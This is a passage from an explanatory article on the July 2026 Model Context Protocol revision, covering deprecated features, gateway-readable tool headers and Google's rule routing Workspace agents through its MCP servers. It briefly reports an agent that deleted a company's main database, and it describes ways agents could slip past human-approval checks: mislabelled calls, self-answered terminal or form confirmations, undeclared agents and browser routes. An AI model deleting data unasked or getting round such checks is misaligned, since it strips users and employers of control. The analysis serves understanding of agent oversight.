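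| Roots | The client listed the folders that a server should work in | Tool arguments, resource addresses or the server's settings | The model names the folder in each call, or somebody fixes it beforehand |
| Logging | A server sent log messages to the client | The error output of a local server, or the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry | Messages may go to the operator's system and never reach her application |

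The Agentic AI Foundation approves of the change, which it sees as narrowing MCP's responsibilities. It argues that MCP gains little by duplicating the model interfaces AI companies already offer and the monitoring tools operators already have. It concedes that servers lose an easy way to work with whichever model the host uses.

Sampling had let the user review both a server's request and the model's answer. Now, if the storage company wants to know whether budget-final-old.docx is a draft, it will send the first page to a model it chooses. The user will see neither the request nor the answer, and may not learn which AI company received her page.

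She loses less in practice than the text suggests. Both reviews were only recommendations, and at the end of July Anthropic's own connector for developers supported only tool calls. The storage company also already had the file. Sampling carried a risk too, since a server could ask the host to include context from the user's other servers, and the maintainers are retiring that option as well. Without sampling, a server has one fewer way to get at her conversation through the host's model.

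The maintainers can remove the three features on 28 July 2027 at the earliest, and only with a separate proposal.

### Tool names that a gateway can read

A gateway is a program between agents and servers that routes, logs, allows or blocks calls. An employer might run one so that calls from all its staff's agents pass through a single point. Before July, a gateway had to open and parse a message to determine its purpose. Under the new revision, a client that reaches a server over HTTP must repeat the method and the tool's name in two headers, as in the third example above. The gateway can then let a call named "find_events" through at once, block "send_payment", and hold "delete_files" until a manager has approved it.

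Servers reject a request if its headers and body do not match. Without that rule, an attacker-controlled agent could label a deletion as a calendar lookup and get it past the gateway.

A tool's name gives a gateway little information for judging a call. The header is the same whether the pattern matches three files or three thousand, and if a server has one broad tool called manage_files, the name doesn't distinguish deletions from searches. The revision lets a server's developer mark particular arguments for copying into headers, which could show a gateway the folder if the developer marks that argument. Servers that run on the user's own computer and exchange messages with the host directly have no HTTP headers.

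The more important gain is that a gateway lets the company paying for it decide when a person must approve an agent's action. An employer can require approval for deletions in every assistant its staff use, whatever the assistants' makers prefer. Google Cloud sells a gateway that covers both MCP and A2A. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that Google Cloud's customers can also require a person's approval before an agent opens sensitive storage, changes permissions or alters a production system. PocketOS, whose agent deleted its main database, needed a rule like that. People using assistants at home have no such gateway.

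### How hard the protocol has become

Anthropic reported that monthly downloads of MCP's kits had quadrupled since the start of 2026, and the maintainers counted close to half a billion. Use inside companies is a better sign of dependence than downloads. Pinterest estimates, according to @IT, that its staff use MCP tools about 66,000 times a month and save about 7,000 hours, or some six minutes per call (7,000 × 60 ÷ 66,000). A company saving that much time would pay to keep its connections working.

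Yet the maintainers did break things:

| Change in July 2026 | What happened to existing software |
|---|---|
| Handshake and sessions removed | Programs that relied on them need new code |
| Questions sent as replies | Servers that use elicitation need restructured code |
| Completion message for web-page confirmations removed | Gone eight months after its introduction |
| Long-running tasks, experimental since November 2025 | Moved to an extension with a different design, so early users must migrate |
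| Sampling, roots and logging deprecated | Keep working until July 2027 at least |

Implementers had about ten weeks between the locked release candidate of 21 May and the final text, a short time for a change that affects this much software. Four official development kits supported the new revision on the first day, which spared programmers who build on them much of the work. No important company publicly refused the change.

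The stateless revision went ahead despite half a billion downloads because the companies that had to do the work wanted it. Operators had asked for a protocol without sessions, and cloud providers such as Amazon and Cloudflare, which sell the machines that MCP servers run on, supported it from the start. A rule that a person must approve every deletion would take host makers about as much work and bring them complaints instead of savings. How hard a standard is to change therefore depends on who benefits as well as on how many programs use it.

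The maintainers wrote of the breaking changes, "We don't intend for that to be the norm", and they expect programs written for the July revision to adopt later ones without rewriting how they connect. The twelve-month minimum before removal, where earlier there was no formal policy, and the conformance test for new proposals both support that expectation. New capabilities can also start as extensions, which have their own version numbers and maintainers and work only where client and server both declare them.

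These rules restrict removal far more than addition. An optional field recording who approved a call would break nothing and could easily go in the metadata that every request now carries, but a compulsory field would break every client that did not send it. An approval rule would therefore probably begin as an extension, which the maintainers say stabilises "before, if ever, moving into the specification". The first candidates for this route are features that vendors want. After July, the maintainers began work on an extension for moving files between clients and tools, and invited developers to try it.

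The Agentic AI Foundation argues that open protocols need room for people "to challenge designs before they harden". The time to challenge MCP's way of connecting probably ended in July, but its treatment of approval can still change, mostly because the protocol specifies so little about it.

### Routes around MCP

Whatever the specification required, it would bind only programs that use MCP, and an agent can delete budget-v1.docx in other ways:

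| Route | Would a rule in MCP apply? | Who could still insist on a person |
|---|---|---|
| The storage company's MCP server | Yes | The host, the server or a gateway |
| The company's ordinary programming interface | No | The storage company |
| A command-line program on the user's computer | No | The program's maker, the storage company, or whatever sandbox the agent runs in |
| The company's website, in the user's browser | No | The storage company, for instance by asking her to sign in again, or the browser's maker |

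The storage company appears in every row because every route ends at its machines, so it can check a request however it arrives. But it has lacked a way to make agents identify themselves and a reason to take the trouble.

### Google closes one of the routes

Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), published on 24 November, announced the general availability of its MCP servers for Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other Workspace services, together with a command-line program for agents that run on a developer's own machine. Google promises "built-in user confirmations", audit logs and administrator controls in both. Its new terms, the Workspace AI Tools Addendum, require agents to connect through the servers or the command-line program. Google will begin enforcing this requirement technically on 1 February 2027. Applications without AI can keep using the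 older programming interfaces.

*Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes the clause, which requires any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" to use "a Google MCP". The next sentence forbids disguising an agent to avoid the rule. The clause mentions only MCP, but Help Net Security reports that the command-line program also satisfies it.

Google had been moving towards this since the spring. When Google (2026) previewed the servers in May, it cited the risks of interface abuse and large-scale data leaks. In November it added a reason that concerns human approval. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, Google had built the older interfaces for "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". An application used to send an email because somebody had clicked Send,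 but an agent with the same token may send one because of a model's output, so the token no longer shows what the user wants. Two Google executives concluded that human confirmation has to "live in the request path".

The confirmations cover actions with large effects. Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026), a Japanese report, lists email to people outside the company, changes to who can open a Drive file, and bulk edits. The agent can draft an email without asking. Each employer's administrators set the policy, and the audit log records both the agent's actions and the user's approvals. This is close to what the research on prompts recommends, because the agent rarely asks for approval and the record is kept outside the host.

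How reliable each confirmation is depends on where the user gives it. If she confirms on a Google page after signing in, Google has evidence that no host can fake, as long as the agent does not have her password. If the question goes through the host as an ordinary form, the host can fill it in itself. If the command-line program asks the question as text in the terminal, the agent operating the terminal could answer it.

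Enforcement also has gaps. Developers themselves declare, by ticking a checkbox, that a program is an agent. Smith reports that agents that are undeclared or have not switched can still call the older interfaces after 1 February, but only at the lowest usage quota and in breach of the terms, for which Google can cut off access or suspend the account. The quota does not affect an agent that clicks Send on Gmail's website in the user's own browser, because it does not use those interfaces. Chan and colleagues had expected separate channels for agents to have this weakness, because developers need them less once agents can handle ordinary web pages.

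The rule gives Google power over its competitors as well as their agents. Google's public Gmail server can search mail and create drafts, but Google reserves sending, replying and forwarding for partners. Smith points out that Anthropic's connector for Claude advertises exactly those reserved functions. An independent developer whose user has granted the same permissions can draft emails but not send them, so the confirmation before an outside email does not yet apply to that developer's customers.

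Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the arrangement a toll gate with Google's own Gemini already inside, and expects it to lead to negotiation over who gets paid. Google starts charging heavy users in April 2027, and Parekh puts the price at $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. If Google billed for every request, an assistant that made 200 a day for each user would cost its maker $0.60 to $3 per user per month, or $600,000 to $3 million for a million users. Some terms protect customers, such as the ban on training models with their data. Another bars developers from using the data to build a rival to Workspace.

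Google did not need a change to MCP's text to do any of this. It holds the mail and files, so an agent maker that refuses its conditions loses access to Gmail. Thota and Calder (2026), in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, put Workspace's reach at 4 billion users and 13 million organisations, so few agent makers can realistically refuse. Card issuers have similar power over payments. The storage company in the drafts example does not, because an assistant's maker could drop it without most users noticing.

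Google's rule might still help the smaller storage company. If the confirmations reach users through elicitation, every host that supports Gmail will have to build a screen for them, and any other server can then use that screen for its own questions. If Google asks for confirmation on its own pages, hosts will have nothing new to build, and the storage company will still encounter clients that can't show its questions to users.
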